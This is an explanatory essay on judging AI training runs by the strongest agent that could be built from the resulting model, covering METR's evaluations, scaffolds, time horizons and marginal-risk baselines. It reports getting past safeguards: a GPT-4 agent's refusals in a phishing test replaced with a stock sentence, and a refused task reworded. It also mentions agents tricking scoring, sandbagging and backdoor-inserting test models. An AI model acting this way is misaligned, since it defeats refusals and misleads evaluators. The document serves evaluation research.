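# Judging an AI training run by the most capable agent that could be built from its model

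## The principle and the terms it uses

In *Evaluating Language-Model Agents on Realistic Autonomous Tasks* (2023), Kinniment, Sato and colleagues at ARC Evals, now called METR, proposed a rule for judging the risk of an AI model before anyone trains it. They wrote that assessments of a proposed training run should consider "the most powerful agents that might be created from the resulting model". Assessors should therefore consider more than the product the developer plans to build. Someone may find a better way to adapt the model a year after the run, or write a better program around it, and assessors should forecast such advances and take them into account.

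A training run is the computation that produces a model's weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour. The models here are large language models, such as OpenAI's GPT-4 and Anthropic's Claude, which take in text and return text. A plain model is one as it leaves training, answering prompts directly without tools or other software around it. Its developer, or anyone else with the right access, can then improve it through post-training enhancements. One kind, fine-tuning, is further training that changes the existing weights at a small fraction of the original cost. Other kinds leave the weights alone and change the prompts, the tools or the surrounding software.

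A little earlier in the same year, Shevlane, Farquhar and colleagues (2023) had described in *Model evaluation for extreme risks* how a developer could assess a run in advance. Before a large run, the developer tests weaker models, some from previous runs and some trained as experiments for the new one, and tries to forecast how the planned model would do on the same tests. If the forecast looks bad enough, the developer delays the run or trains a smaller model. Shevlane and colleagues also wanted new tests after release whenever the developer fine-tunes the model further or gives it new tools, and they expected users to find prompting strategies that nobody had foreseen. Under ARC Evals' principle, the assessment before the run must also account for these later changes, so forecasting the new model's test scores is only part of it.

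### How a model becomes an agent

A model on its own cannot open a file on a computer, so it cannot summarise a file called info.txt, the small task Kinniment and colleagues use to illustrate their method. It needs a scaffold, which is a program that passes the model's commands to the computer and returns the results. ARC Evals calls a model and a scaffold together an agent. *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, by Anthropic's engineers, uses the word in the same way, but also calls the scaffold a harness.

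The scaffold first sends the model a prompt that lists the available commands and states the task. The model returns some reasoning, which says to look at the file first, and an action, which is a command that prints the file. The scaffold extracts the command from the text and runs it. Then it adds the output to the end of the record so far and sends it all back to the model as a new prompt. This prompt contains the text of info.txt, so the model can now write the summary and submit it.

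The model's weights don't change while the agent works, so the agent retains only the text the scaffold has kept from earlier steps. The quality of the scaffold matters partly because, if it cuts the record in the wrong place, the model loses track of what it has already tried.

Longer tasks repeat the same loop many more times, and every round costs money. Models process text in tokens, which are pieces about the size of a short word, and the computing needed grows with the number of tokens the model reads and writes. Evaluators therefore set a token budget, a cap on the tokens a model may use on one task. If the budget is too small, a capable agent can look incapable. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* reports that METR checks for this after its test runs.

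The wording of the task can matter as much as the budget. In *Reproducing ARC Evals' recent report on language model agents* (2023), Thomas Broadley describes repeating ARC Evals' tests with an agent he built from GPT-4. The agent refused one task, which was to search a computer's files for the password associated with a certain email address. When Broadley changed the instruction to ask for information related to the email address, the agent completed the task with the same model and scaffold.

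Elicitation is the attempt to get a model to show the most it can do on a task. It includes choosing the prompts, scaffold and tools, and sometimes fine-tuning the model. METR's staff do this on a small set of practice tasks, where they pick a scaffold for the new model and fix failures unrelated to its ability. They then run the agent on a separate, larger set of tasks and report those results. Keeping the two sets separate prevents the staff from tuning the agent to the tasks it is scored on.

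METR expresses those results as a time horizon, a measure its researchers introduced in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025). A task's length is the time a skilled human needs to complete it, so if that person takes five minutes to read info.txt and summarise it, this is a five-minute task, however quickly an agent finishes. The researchers collect these human times for a large set of tasks, record how often an agent succeeds at each, and fit a logistic (S-shaped) curve that gives the agent's chance of success for any human time. The agent's 50% time horizon is the human time at which the curve crosses 50%. Evaluators can use the same curve to find the time horizon for a stricter threshold, such as 80% success.

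METR measures time horizons on tasks mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, with clear instructions and answers that a computer can check. The human times come from people who are new to the particular project. METR says it is a common misreading that an agent with a two-hour horizon can work alone for two hours, or can do whatever a person does in two hours. Success also varies among tasks of similar length. An agent built on OpenAI's GPT-5, with a horizon of about two hours and 17 minutes, always succeeded at around a third of the tasks that take a person between 90 minutes and three hours, always failed at another third, and had results that varied from run to run on the rest.

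### The 2023 study

ARC Evals put forward its general principle in a report on how close language-model agents were to being able to acquire resources, copy themselves and adapt to new obstacles in the outside world. It called this combination of abilities autonomous replication and adaptation. An agent with these abilities might keep gathering money and computing power with no clear limit, and ARC Evals hoped that tests could give early warning.

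Kinniment and colleagues built four agents on versions of GPT-4 and Claude and gave each the same 12 tasks. Of the 48 runs, nine succeeded and three partially succeeded. All the successes came from four of the easier tasks: finding a password, listing the most-read articles on the BBC's news site, looking up a figure on Wikipedia, and making a phone call through an online service. No agent managed to set up a Bitcoin wallet, get another language model running on a rented server, or fine-tune an open model to handle longer texts.

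The hardest tasks also included a phishing attack, in which the agent had to obtain the university login of a particular student who had volunteered. The researchers oversaw every step and let no email leave the organisation. The agent drafted an email and part of a fake website. But it had researched a different person with the same name, its login page was unconvincing, and it kept clicking the wrong part of a web-hosting company's page, so the site never went online.

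ARC Evals chose the tasks so that an agent unable to do almost all of them would be unlikely to be capable of replicating and adapting on its own. Failure on the tasks was therefore good evidence about the four agents, but much weaker evidence about GPT-4 and Claude, since someone else could build a different agent from the same models. The researchers did not think that their agents captured the models' full abilities or gave a robust upper bound on them. They also offered little assurance about the next generation of models. For a model trained with, for example, a hundred times as much effective compute (computing power adjusted for better algorithms), they wanted further tests during the training run.

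One run per task is a small sample. An agent that succeeds on a quarter of its attempts has a 75% chance of failing a single run, but over ten independent attempts its chance of succeeding at least once is 1 − 0.75¹⁰, or about 94%. METR now runs every task six times.

Kinniment and colleagues named three ways others might get stronger agents out of the same models: fine-tuning, better scaffolds and prompts, and purpose-built tools. They had some evidence on fine-tuning, because OpenAI had given them both an early version of GPT-4 and the public version, which had been fine-tuned further to make it more helpful and less harmful. The public version completed three more of the twelve tasks than the early one. With so few tasks, luck may account for some of the gap. The result is still a reason to doubt that testing an early version reveals a model's limits, because the additional fine-tuning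 apparently improved performance on tasks of this kind even though OpenAI had not been trying to do so.

Evidence about the effect of scaffolds and prompts soon came from outside ARC Evals. Broadley wrote a fairly simple agent and spent two or three hours improving its prompt. His agent completed every task that any of ARC Evals' agents had completed. It also set up the Bitcoin wallet, which none of theirs had done, by installing a software library that could generate the keys. The comparison was not controlled, because Broadley reworded at least one task, ran the agent on a laptop instead of a cloud server, and could approve or edit each command. He didn't try three of the tasks because he expected the agent to fail at them, and on the task of setting up a model on a rented server it did slightly worse than the best of the original four agents. But one extra success is enough to show that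 the original agents had not reached the limit of what GPT-4 could do.

The case for purpose-built tools rests more on how the agents failed. If an agent finds a web-hosting company, opens the right page and then keeps clicking on the wrong element, its browser is as much a problem as its planning. The scaffolds of 2023 showed web pages to the model as text, and a clearer format might have helped it click on the right element. It would not have helped with the mistaken identity or the unconvincing login page.

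ARC Evals judged that, without access to fine-tuning, casual users of the versions of GPT-4 and Claude available at the time were highly unlikely to come close to building an agent that could replicate and adapt. This conclusion is limited to those users and does not cover a well-funded laboratory that holds the weights.

The study is now out of date as a measure of what agents can do. GPT-4's time horizon was about four minutes, but by May 2026 METR was warning that its tasks could not reliably measure horizons above 16 hours. In November, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reported rapid improvement in the abilities that matter for AI research.

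### The plain model, the tested agent and the best agent

One of the 2023 tasks, counting the dogs in an image file, shows why "Can GPT-4 do this?" is an ambiguous question.

If the question is about the plain model, the answer is no, because the model has no way to open the file. That is very little evidence of what would happen once somebody connected the model to a computer.

If the question is about a tested agent, the answer depends on which agent was tested. None of ARC Evals' four agents completed the task. Broadley's agent sometimes wrote a script that sent the picture to an Amazon image-recognition service. That plan was sound, but the agent then misread the reply and reported one dog when there were three.

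The principle concerns what the best agent anyone might build from the model would do, rather than either of these. No experiment can show this directly, but here one can make a fair guess. The remaining error was in reading one reply from one service, and a few extra lines in the scaffold would probably have removed it. An evaluator who recorded only "did not complete" would have missed how close the model came to completing the task.

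A determined builder could write those extra lines and keep adding more until they had an ordinary program that counts dogs without using the model. "The best possible agent" therefore has no definite meaning until we specify how much work the builder may put in, and with what skill and resources. This hardly matters for counting dogs, but it matters for phishing, because a criminal who supplies the plan and the website and uses the model only to write the email has a very different tool from one who types a single instruction and leaves the rest to the model.

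Wherever that line is drawn, the best agent inside it is at least as capable as any agent inside it tested so far. If a tested agent genuinely succeeds at a task, the best agent could therefore succeed too. METR has people review suspicious runs because agents sometimes trick the scoring without doing the task. To conclude from a tested agent's failure that no agent built from the model would succeed, an evaluator needs further evidence about how much better the agent could have been. The 2023 study had little such evidence beyond the comparison of the two versions of GPT-4.

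An evaluator has even less evidence about a proposed training run, because the model does not exist yet. There is no agent to test and no near miss to learn from. The evaluator has to base any conclusions about the model's best agents on weaker models and on how much people have improved those models after training.

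## The argument for the principle, and which agents count

Kinniment and colleagues state their principle for judging training runs in one sentence and give their reasons only in passing, but their report and other work from the time supply a four-premise argument. First, AI systems do harm through what agents do in the world. Second, the same weights can support agents of very different ability. Third, people go on improving a model after the decision to train it, often for a tiny fraction of the training cost. Fourth, the developer doesn't control all of these people and can't recall published or stolen weights. If all of this is true, a developer that judges a run only by the product it plans to sell overlooks agents that may be far more dangerous than the product.

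### From weights to harm

A model's weights can do harm only when somebody puts the model to work, either in an agent that acts by itself or by following the model's advice step by step. *CENTRY* (2026), a proposal for estimating and regulating AI risk, defines that risk as expected harm, which is the sum over all possible outcomes of each outcome's probability multiplied by the harm it would do. The probabilities and the harms can both change while the weights stay the same. For example, a bank can make a successful theft less likely by improving its fraud checks, and a criminal can make one more likely by giving the model better tools.

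One can turn this thought against the principle. Narayanan and Kapoor (2024), in *AI safety is not a model property*, argue that with few exceptions it makes no sense to ask how safe a model is until one knows where and how people will use it. They point out that the text of a phishing email is innocuous, and that the malicious part is the web page or attachment, which the model is never given. A would-be bioterrorist struggles mainly with getting materials, growing cultures and spreading them, and most of the questions that come up along the way are ordinary biology questions. A developer deciding on a training run knows very little about these circumstances.

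Narayanan and Kapoor are right about refusals, their main target. No training will enable a model to tell a marketing email from a phishing email if the two are identical. But whether to train a model at all is a different decision. Cullen O'Keefe replied in *AI safety is sometimes a model property* (2024) that some safety measures belong at the level of the model and others at the level of the system or its surroundings. Delaying a training run is a model-level measure, and it affects every later agent at once. Narayanan and Kapoor themselves want testers to stop asking whether anyone can misuse a model, since the answer is always yes, and to find out how far the best current models extend what attackers can do, building better attack tools if necessary. That comes close to ARC Evals' principle. Narayanan and Kapoor's objection does establish that the best agent's ability is only one part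 of a risk estimate, since an agent that writes perfect phishing emails does less harm where the mail filters are good.

Broadley's extra success with GPT-4 is some evidence that the same weights support very different agents. The 2023 study contains a starker case. OpenAI and Anthropic had trained their models to refuse unethical requests, and in the phishing run the agent refused ten times, in about 6% of its actions. Each time, a researcher replaced the refusal with a stock sentence such as "I will make a plan to accomplish this task". The sentence contained no information about the task, but it was usually enough for the model to carry on. A builder who can edit the model's earlier replies can therefore turn an agent that declines the attack into one that attempts it.

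The argument requires only that some enhancements make a large difference on some tasks. A sceptic may object that scaffolds can't give a model knowledge or reasoning it lacks. One commenter on Gabriel Alfour's *We are likely in an AI overhang and this is bad* (2025) noted that Claude Opus 4 scored 67% on a set of programming problems with little more than a command line, against 74% with a fuller scaffold. That small gap is weak evidence about web browsing, where builders had put in much less work, and no evidence about fine-tuning.

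### Improvements after the decision to train

Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023), in *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, reviewed five kinds of enhancement: tools, prompts, scaffolds, ways of choosing among several candidate answers, and better data for fine-tuning. They estimated that the computing for fine-tuning typically costs less than 1% of the original training cost, and sometimes less than 0.01%. They put the computing cost of training GPT-4 at about $50 million, so fine-tuning it would typically cost less than $500,000, and sometimes less than $5,000. Many organisations that could not afford a $50 million training run could afford $5,000 for fine-tuning.

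Computing isn't the only expense, though. One of the enhancements in the review depended on people checking 800,000 steps of mathematical reasoning by hand, which would take more than 1,100 hours at five seconds a step. Some builders also spend far more than 1% on computing. In March 2026 the coding company Cursor released Composer 2, which it made by further training Kimi K2.5, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot. According to VentureBeat's *Cursor's Composer 2 was secretly built on a Chinese AI model*, only about a quarter of the total computing went into the Kimi base, and the rest went into Cursor's own training. Cursor's *Introducing Composer 2.5* describes a stronger model that the company built in May on the same Kimi weights.

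Costly enhancements like these add to the agents somebody might build, so they don't weaken the case for looking beyond the developer's product. But the most capable agent that could be built will depend heavily on the builder's budget.

A better objection is that a developer need not settle everything in advance, because it can test its model again when training ends and whenever someone publishes a better scaffold. Davidson and colleagues partly accept this. If customers use a model through an API, which passes text to and from the model on the developer's computers, the developer can monitor what they send, restrict features and cut people off. Davidson and colleagues think such monitoring could reduce the need for a safety margin, the gap a developer keeps between the capability it has measured and the level it considers dangerous.

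That only works while the developer alone holds the weights. Once it has published them, anyone may have a copy, and the developer can't see what people do with the copies or take them back. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) warns that comparing a model with its rivals on release day does not show how much harm it could do later. Its example is DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese open-weight model trained to reason at length. Stronger reasoning makes misuse more practical if the model's protections are easy to get around, and users can weaken those protections further by fine-tuning. Theft has the same effect as publication. Kinniment and colleagues allowed for theft in their definition of autonomous replication and adaptation, which does not require an agent to be able to steal its own weights. They wanted a threshold that would still limit the risk after someone else had leaked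 or stolen them.

A developer that intends to publish its model could still train it first and decide about publication later. But the weights can be stolen as soon as they exist, and the developer's staff can immediately start building agents from them. Part of the risk therefore begins with training, and the rest can be addressed when the developer decides whether to publish. For a developer with good security and a monitored API, the argument gives a reason to consider future agents before the run, but a weaker reason to treat every conceivable one as if it were already in use.

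### Why "could be built" needs limits

Kinniment and colleagues set no limits on the agents that "might be created". If assessors must count anything that anyone might ever do with a model, every proposed run looks catastrophic and the principle can't help them tell one run from another. Three imaginary agents help show the problem.

A developer could build an agent from a small, weak model by writing a scaffold that forwards every request to the strongest model on the market and returns its answer. The agent would be excellent, but removing the weak model would change nothing, so the agent's ability would be no reason to stop the weak model's training run. Fine-tuning can also give a weak model abilities that come from a stronger one, though this is harder to see. Davidson and colleagues describe Orca, a small model that researchers fine-tuned on detailed answers from GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 until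 it roughly matched ChatGPT on a broad range of tests. Much of that ability came from the teachers, and the method can't improve the largest models, which have no better teacher to learn from. A weak model may still contribute something important, for instance by carrying out a harmful step that the strong model refuses. An assessor can test for this by replacing the weak model with another freely available model and checking whether the agent gets worse.

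A builder might fine-tune a model with as much computing as its developer used for the original run. If most of the resulting agent's capability comes from the fine-tuning, the builder might have ended up with much the same agent by starting from another model. Cursor used even more computing than this when it built Composer 2 from Kimi K2.5. *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026) describes a long stage of further training on mostly code, followed by reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks and training strengthens whatever earned a high score. No natural boundary separates fine-tuning on this scale from a new training run, which would deserve its own assessment. An assessor can avoid the problem by fixing the builder's budget and asking what the same money would have bought without the model in question. Cursor could have started from a different open-weight model, so the risk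 assessment of Kimi K2.5 should include whatever difference that would have made, not everything Composer 2 can do.

The last agent has a prompt that already contains the answer. Someone can write a working break-in program, paste it into the prompt and tell the model to repeat it. The agent then "succeeds" at hacking although it can only copy. As with the program that counts dogs, the builder has done the work. The same problem arises even when nobody knows which prompt to write. For any account, some possible prompt contains the password, so if assessors take the maximum over every possible prompt, any model that can copy text can break into any account. The only agents that count are therefore those a builder could find, given what that builder knows.

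An assessor therefore has to say who the builder is, including their skill and what they know at the start. The assessor also has to say what access they have, how much money, labour and computing they can spend, and by what date they must finish. With these fixed, one can define the reachable capability of a model M as a maximum:

R(M; builder, access, spending, date) = the highest C(A) among all agents A that contain M and that this builder could find and build with this access and spending by this date.

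C(A) is the agent's score on the task in question, such as its success rate at breaking into a test network, or its time horizon. More spending or wider access can raise R but cannot lower it, because they add agents to the set without removing any. The same is true of a later date, provided the builder doesn't lose access. ARC Evals' conclusion about casual users without fine-tuning was already roughly this kind of statement, although it included no budget or date.

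Let R₀ be the best score that the same builder could reach with the same spending by the same date, but without M. The training run then adds R − R₀, or nothing if R₀ is higher. The scaffold that calls a stronger model adds nothing, since its builder could call that model directly. The prompt that contains the answer also adds nothing.

"Without M" could mean a world with no modern AI or a world with every rival model in it. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) recommends setting limits on the increase in risk where AI worsens an existing danger such as cyberattacks. It recommends expressing that increase in absolute terms, because a 5% rise in heart attack deaths means far more deaths than a 5% rise in shark attack deaths. But it finds the right baseline unclear for many risks. It warns that if companies include the models they expect from competitors in the baseline, each may behave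 recklessly partly because it expects the others to.

Suppose five developers release models one after another, and each raises a criminal group's chance of success by two percentage points over the best model already available. Each model stays under a limit of three points, but together they raise the group's chance by ten. *Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting* describes this pattern, in which each model looks safe enough while the total risk becomes unacceptable, and *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) compares it to a frog in slowly heating water. For open-weight models, *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) rejects the practice of comparing each release with the developer's previous one. The forum post *Marginal risk is BS* objects to judging models by marginal risk at all, and compares it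 to a laboratory that has a 1% chance each month of starting a pandemic and excuses this by pointing to what others are doing anyway. GovAI's *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors* found that some companies' safety frameworks nevertheless let them relax protections once a competitor has released a similar model with weaker ones.

It seems best to calculate R₀ twice. Comparing the run against a baseline from before modern AI shows how much danger AI has added altogether, while comparing it against a baseline that includes today's models shows how much danger the developer would avoid by cancelling this one run. A developer that reports only the second comparison can make almost any run look harmless by waiting for a rival to go first. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025) uses the first kind of baseline, estimating the risk from an attack with no significant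 help from AI and then the risk when attackers make full use of AI. It does this separately for scenarios that each specify a class of attacker, a target and a method, such as a capable group attacking small firms with ransomware.

### One model, three builders

Heron is a hypothetical model that its developer plans to offer through a monitored API. The agent's task is to break into a practice network that imitates a regional hospital's, with no human help once it has started. All the numbers in this example are invented.

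| Builder | Access to Heron | Spending | Deadline | Best agent with Heron | Best agent without it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Casual user | Monitored API | $200 and a few evenings | One month after release | 5% | 4% |
| Well-funded criminal group | Stolen weights | $5 million, 20 engineers | One year after the theft | 55% | 35% |
| Developer's own staff | Weights, training data, unpublished methods | $50 million, 100 engineers | Six months after training | 70% | 40% |

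The casual user gets almost nothing from Heron. It refuses many of the necessary steps, the developer closes accounts that look suspicious, and free models are nearly as good for someone with this little time. The criminal group can fine-tune the refusals away and train Heron on its own practice networks without anyone monitoring it. It could have done the same to an open-weight model, which is why its figure without Heron is already 35%. The developer's staff can do everything the group can, with more computing power and methods no outsider has seen. Without Heron, they would have to use the company's previous model.

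Suppose an outside evaluator tests Heron with an ordinary scaffold and reports a success rate of 15%. That is three times what the casual user could achieve and little more than a quarter of what the criminal group could. The test may have been competent, but it measured only one agent, so its result is a poor estimate of what either of them could achieve.

Which row matters depends on the decision. The casual user's row matters for deciding whether to open the API, while the criminal group's is a reason to spend money on guarding the weights. The staff's row bears most directly on whether to train Heron at all, because they can build their agents without any release or theft. If the developer published the weights, the group and everyone else could get them without stealing them. The gaps between the rows also narrow over time. Once somebody publishes a scaffold as good as the criminals',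 the casual user can download it, and only the refusals and the monitoring will still limit what that user can do.

### Ranges instead of a single maximum

Percentages like these look far more exact than anything an assessor could know before a run. A forecast that reflects this uncertainty might give a 50% chance that the criminal group's best agent succeeds less than half the time, a 35% chance that it succeeds between 50% and 80% of the time, and a 15% chance that it succeeds more often than that. If there is also a 10% chance that the group steals the weights, and the two are independent, the chance that the group ends up with an agent in the top range is 1.5%. The developer can weigh that number against the benefits of the run, or lower it by improving security. The single figure of 55% would have left out the top range, and a worst case would have been no more useful, because someone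 can always imagine an agent that succeeds every time.

The most capable agents in the range may also account for most of the expected harm. Under *CENTRY*'s definition, each outcome counts in proportion to both its probability and its severity. If an agent that succeeds 90% of the time would do ten times as much damage as one that succeeds half the time, even a modest chance of the more capable agent can account for most of the total.

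The number of builders also matters. If ten groups each have a 5% chance of finding an especially effective way to fine-tune the model, and they work independently, the chance that at least one finds it is 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 40%. The actual chance is lower, because the groups read the same papers and would tend to succeed or fail together. But the first group to succeed may publish its method, and then all ten have it. A forecast for one typical group would miss both the higher chance that some group succeeds and the spread of the method to the others.

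Evaluators have little data on which to base a probability distribution before a run, so it rests largely on judgment. A developer eager to start training can take a few percentage points off the top range without anybody being able to prove the estimate wrong. A maximum is better evidence when evaluators can establish one, because if no agent within a group's reach can get into the network, it doesn't much matter how likely the theft is. When they can't establish one, the distribution at least gives them a basis for choosing a safety margin. Davidson and colleagues suggest applying protective measures below the level of capability considered dangerous, to leave room for later enhancements, and the width of the range indicates how far below.

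### Standing in for the attacker

Once a model exists, a more direct way to learn what a given builder could do with it is to have people who are better at the job try, and see how far they get. Joshua Clymer, an AI safety researcher, calls such a team a bounding adversary. His example is a red team, a group that plays the attacker, of 100 full-time contractors standing in for lone terrorists. The contractors probably outnumber the terrorists and are probably more skilled, so if they can't get dangerous help out of the model, it is reasonable to expect that lone terrorists can't either. Outsiders can check this reasoning because it depends on comparing labour and skill.

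This approach breaks down for published weights, because no developer can hire a team more able than the entire machine-learning community over the next several years. For a model that stays on the developer's servers, Clymer proposes testing under present conditions and repeating the tests as they change. When someone publishes a better fine-tuning method, the red team can use it as soon as the terrorists can, so the team keeps its advantage as long as nobody steals the weights.

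A red team like this puts an upper bound on what people can do with a model. Clymer treats what the model itself might do in deployment as a separate problem. Suppose a company uses a model to write software and worries that it will insert backdoors, hidden flaws that let an intruder in later. There may be no human attacker for a red team to outclass, so the evaluators need a stand-in for the model that is at least as dangerous as the real model could be. They prompt or fine-tune a copy to insert as many backdoors as it can into practice problems, then see how many get past the company's safeguards.

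The two problems differ when a model deliberately underperforms in tests, which researchers call sandbagging. Suppose a model has a dangerous ability that no prompt or fine-tuning brings out. If the red team is more able than the attackers, the attackers won't bring it out either, and the estimate of human misuse still holds. But the model could still use the ability on its own in deployment. To rule this out by fine-tuning, evaluators would have to show that a model that sandbags on the test would also sandbag on the training examples, that the training penalises the sandbagging, and that the penalty removes it. Clymer is just as worried about more ordinary failures. For example, a model trained to imitate human demonstrations may do worse than it would by some method that no human would think of.

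ARC Evals' principle applies more naturally to agents built by people, since it is about agents that someone might create. But ARC Evals was testing for autonomous replication and adaptation, which is dangerous partly because an agent might do it when nobody wants it to. An assessor of a training run therefore needs to estimate both what agents people could build from the model and what an agent could do when nobody wants it to.

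### Should evaluators build the strongest agents they can?

If the danger depends on the best agents, evaluators have a reason to build very good ones, and they may then be doing the work of the companies whose models they assess. Paul Christiano, a co-author of the 2023 study, addressed this worry in an essay that year. He argued that companies were spending billions of dollars on larger models, and that if they spent only millions on agents, there would be an overhang, meaning abilities that people could bring out with a little more work. Companies would eventually spend more on agents, which would then improve very quickly. On this view, it is safer to make some of the easy improvements early, while the underlying models are still weak.

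Christiano guessed that if better agents speed up AI by one day now, they might slow it down by half a day later, because people will already have made the easy improvements (he found anything from zero to 0.9 days defensible). An extra day then, with powerful systems to study and governments paying attention, might be worth twice as much as a day now. The half day gained would therefore make up for the day lost, so he was ambivalent about improving agents for its own sake. He was much more confident about publishing what agents can and can't do, and made what he called a wild guess that the benefits were five to ten times the harm from faster progress.

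Christiano argued partly that agents of this kind work in steps that people can read and check. A critic replied that developers would get better results by training agents end to end on complicated tasks, and that the steps would then become harder to follow. The prediction about better results has held up well for coding agents. Cursor, for example, trained Composer 2.5 with reinforcement learning on attempts that could run to hundreds of thousands of tokens. Building coding agents is also no longer a neglected field, since companies now sell them as major products. Christiano's overhang argument may still apply to work that has had less attention, such as running a shop or using a graphical web browser.

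In *We are likely in an AI overhang and this is bad*, Alfour sees the overhang as a reason to distrust evaluators altogether. Companies race to train the next model before anyone has learned to use the last one, so by the time a test shows that a model has reached a danger threshold, its untapped abilities may be well beyond it. Alfour argues in the comments that evaluators either miss these abilities and create false confidence, or find them and do public work on making AI stronger.

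Several people replied that Alfour was exaggerating the overhang. One guessed that it had shrunk or held steady since GPT-4, because developers now use reinforcement learning to bring out much of what a model can do. The same person guessed that spending huge sums on computing power when a model is used might reveal abilities only six to twelve months early. Another noted that METR had gained less from its work on scaffolds than it would have from waiting six months for developers' next improvements. Krueger argued that current elicitation methods will probably fail on sufficiently advanced systems, perhaps gradually and without any obvious sign, which is a reason to expect the overhang to grow. Nobody in the exchange had measured the overhang. One participant suggested asking whether the best models from six, twelve or eighteen months earlier could match current ones if people applied everything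 they had since learned. If they could, evaluators at the time missed a great deal.

Building capable agents to test a model can speed up AI progress, but evaluators add little if hobbyists were about to build the same agent anyway. The principle also covers agents that nobody else is close to building, though, and developers have little reason to look for these. Narayanan and Kapoor observe that a company that built the most powerful attack system it could might have to admit that it was knowingly releasing a model fit for attacks. For this reason, Narayanan and Kapoor would rather have third parties do the work. Those third parties can publish what an agent achieved without publishing how to make it. Kinniment and colleagues did not release the code for their four agents, and they listed the results under numbers instead of names, which made it harder for companies to compete on the tests.

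## How much scaffolds and the developer's own post-training add

Researchers have measured parts of this overhang by improving a model in a specific way and comparing its scores before and after. Gains are hard to compare across tests, because ten extra points in mathematics and ten in web browsing may represent very different amounts of progress. Davidson and colleagues therefore estimated how much extra training would have produced the same gain.

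### Gains measured in training compute

Let P(C) be the score of a plain model trained with an amount of computing C, and let P*(C) be the score of the same model with some enhancement. The enhancement's compute-equivalent gain is the number k for which

P(kC) = P*(C).

If k is 5, the enhancement helps as much on that test as training the model with five times the compute.

One worked case in the 2023 review concerns PaLM, a family of Google models, and a prompt containing a few solved problems that leads the model to write out its reasoning before it answers. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, this prompt improved the version of PaLM with 62 billion weights more than scaling up to 540 billion weights did. Google trained both versions on the same 780 billion tokens, so training compute was proportional to the number of weights. The prompt therefore helped as much as increasing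 training compute about ninefold (540/62).

That figure is probably too high. Google had trained the largest PaLM on too little text for its size, so a better-trained version would have scored higher and made the prompt look less impressive. Davidson and colleagues found smaller gains from the same kind of prompt with newer models.

Often no larger model matches the enhanced one, so k has to be estimated from a fitted line. For example, checking 800,000 reasoning steps by hand raised a model's mathematics score by about 8 points, while pretraining with roughly 200 times the compute raised it by 20 points. If scores rise in proportion to the logarithm of compute, the hand-checking had the same effect as multiplying pretraining compute by 200^(8/20), or about 8.

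Davidson and colleagues ran no experiments of their own and took their data from other researchers' papers. These are some of their estimates for the five types of enhancement:

| Type | Example | Compute-equivalent gain | Extra training, as a share of the original | Cost of each use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tools | Fine-tuning a small model to use a calculator, a search engine and other tools (Toolformer) | Over 20 on facts, arithmetic and dates | 0.1% | Unchanged |
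| Prompts | Step-by-step reasoning | About 9 on school mathematics | None | Up to 10 times |
| Scaffolds | A program that searches through possible actions (LATS) | Over 10 on short programming problems | None | About 80 times |
| Choosing among answers | A trained checker that picks the best of 100 solutions | Over 26 on school mathematics | 0.05% | 200 times |
| Better fine-tuning data | Carefully cleaned scientific papers (Minerva) | About 5 on school mathematics, over 67 on harder problems | 10% | Unchanged |

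Davidson and colleagues summed up the review by saying that some enhancements are worth 5 to 20 times the training compute at less than 1% of the cost. That 1% covers only the extra training. Some enhancements also make each use of the model far more expensive, as the last column shows.

The gains depend heavily on the task. Toolformer had access to a translation system but did not become noticeably better at translation. Putting solved examples in GPT-3's prompt improved its results as much as using more than 26 times the training compute on one collection of language tests, but only as much as about doubling it on two others. More training tends to improve a model at almost everything, while most enhancements help with only a few things. A model whose gain on one test is equivalent to 20 times the training compute is therefore not as good overall as a model trained with 20 times the compute.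 Researchers who publish a new method may also choose the tests on which it does best.

One cannot multiply the gains from different enhancements, because they may fix some of the same failures. Suppose a plain model solves 50 problems out of 100. A better prompt would fix 20 of its failures, and a trained checker would also fix 20, but 15 of these are the same problems, so the two together fix 25. If every 20 points would otherwise take ten times the training compute, each enhancement alone is equivalent to a tenfold increase in compute. Together they are equivalent to an increase of 10^(25/20), or about 18 times, rather than the 100 times that multiplying their gains would give.

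For Minerva, fine-tuning on the cleaned papers was worth about 5 times the compute on both GSM8K and a set of science questions. Letting the model answer many times and taking its most common answer raised the gain to 12 times on the science questions but only 6 times on GSM8K. Enhancements can also depend on each other. For example, a web browser is useless to a model without a loop in which to use it. Davidson and colleagues suspected that returns usually diminish with each enhancement added for the same task, but they had too little data to test this.

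Compute-equivalent gain isn't meaningful on some tests. For a set of competition mathematics problems, a fitted line put the gain from Minerva's fine-tuning and repeated answers at 1.2 million, which Davidson and colleagues considered implausible. Estimates this large can appear when plain models barely improve with size, because matching even a modest improvement would then take an enormous amount of compute. Many agent tasks have no compute-equivalent gain at all, because a model without a scaffold can't play Minecraft or operate a chemistry robot, no matter how long its developer trains it. The measure therefore works worst for scaffolds, and most later researchers have compared one agent with another instead.

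### GPT-4 before and after OpenAI's post-training

Developers train language models in stages. In the first stage, called pretraining, the model learns to predict the next token in a huge amount of text. This produces a base model, which continues whatever text it is given and often doesn't follow instructions. In post-training, the developer then teaches the model to follow instructions, use tools and solve problems.

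In March 2024, METR published an experiment that separated what OpenAI's post-training had added to GPT-4 from what METR could add with better agents. The 195 tasks included solving programming puzzles, repairing broken servers, researching questions on the web, and making rough numerical estimates. Each agent could use up to 500,000 tokens per task, by which point success rates had levelled off.

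METR first put the GPT-4 base model in a basic scaffold that let it run commands and short programs. This agent succeeded at 5% of the tasks (±2 percentage points). With the public version of GPT-4 from June 2023, the same scaffold reached 30% (±6 points). OpenAI's post-training therefore raised the success rate about as much as switching METR's best agent from GPT-3.5 Turbo, OpenAI's previous model, to GPT-4.

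METR then tried to improve the agent itself. It added tools for browsing, editing files and looking at images, and rewrote the prompts. The most elaborate version also proposed eight actions at every step and chose among them with a second model, which METR had trained on 8,947 human ratings of earlier actions. This agent reached 38%, again give or take six points.

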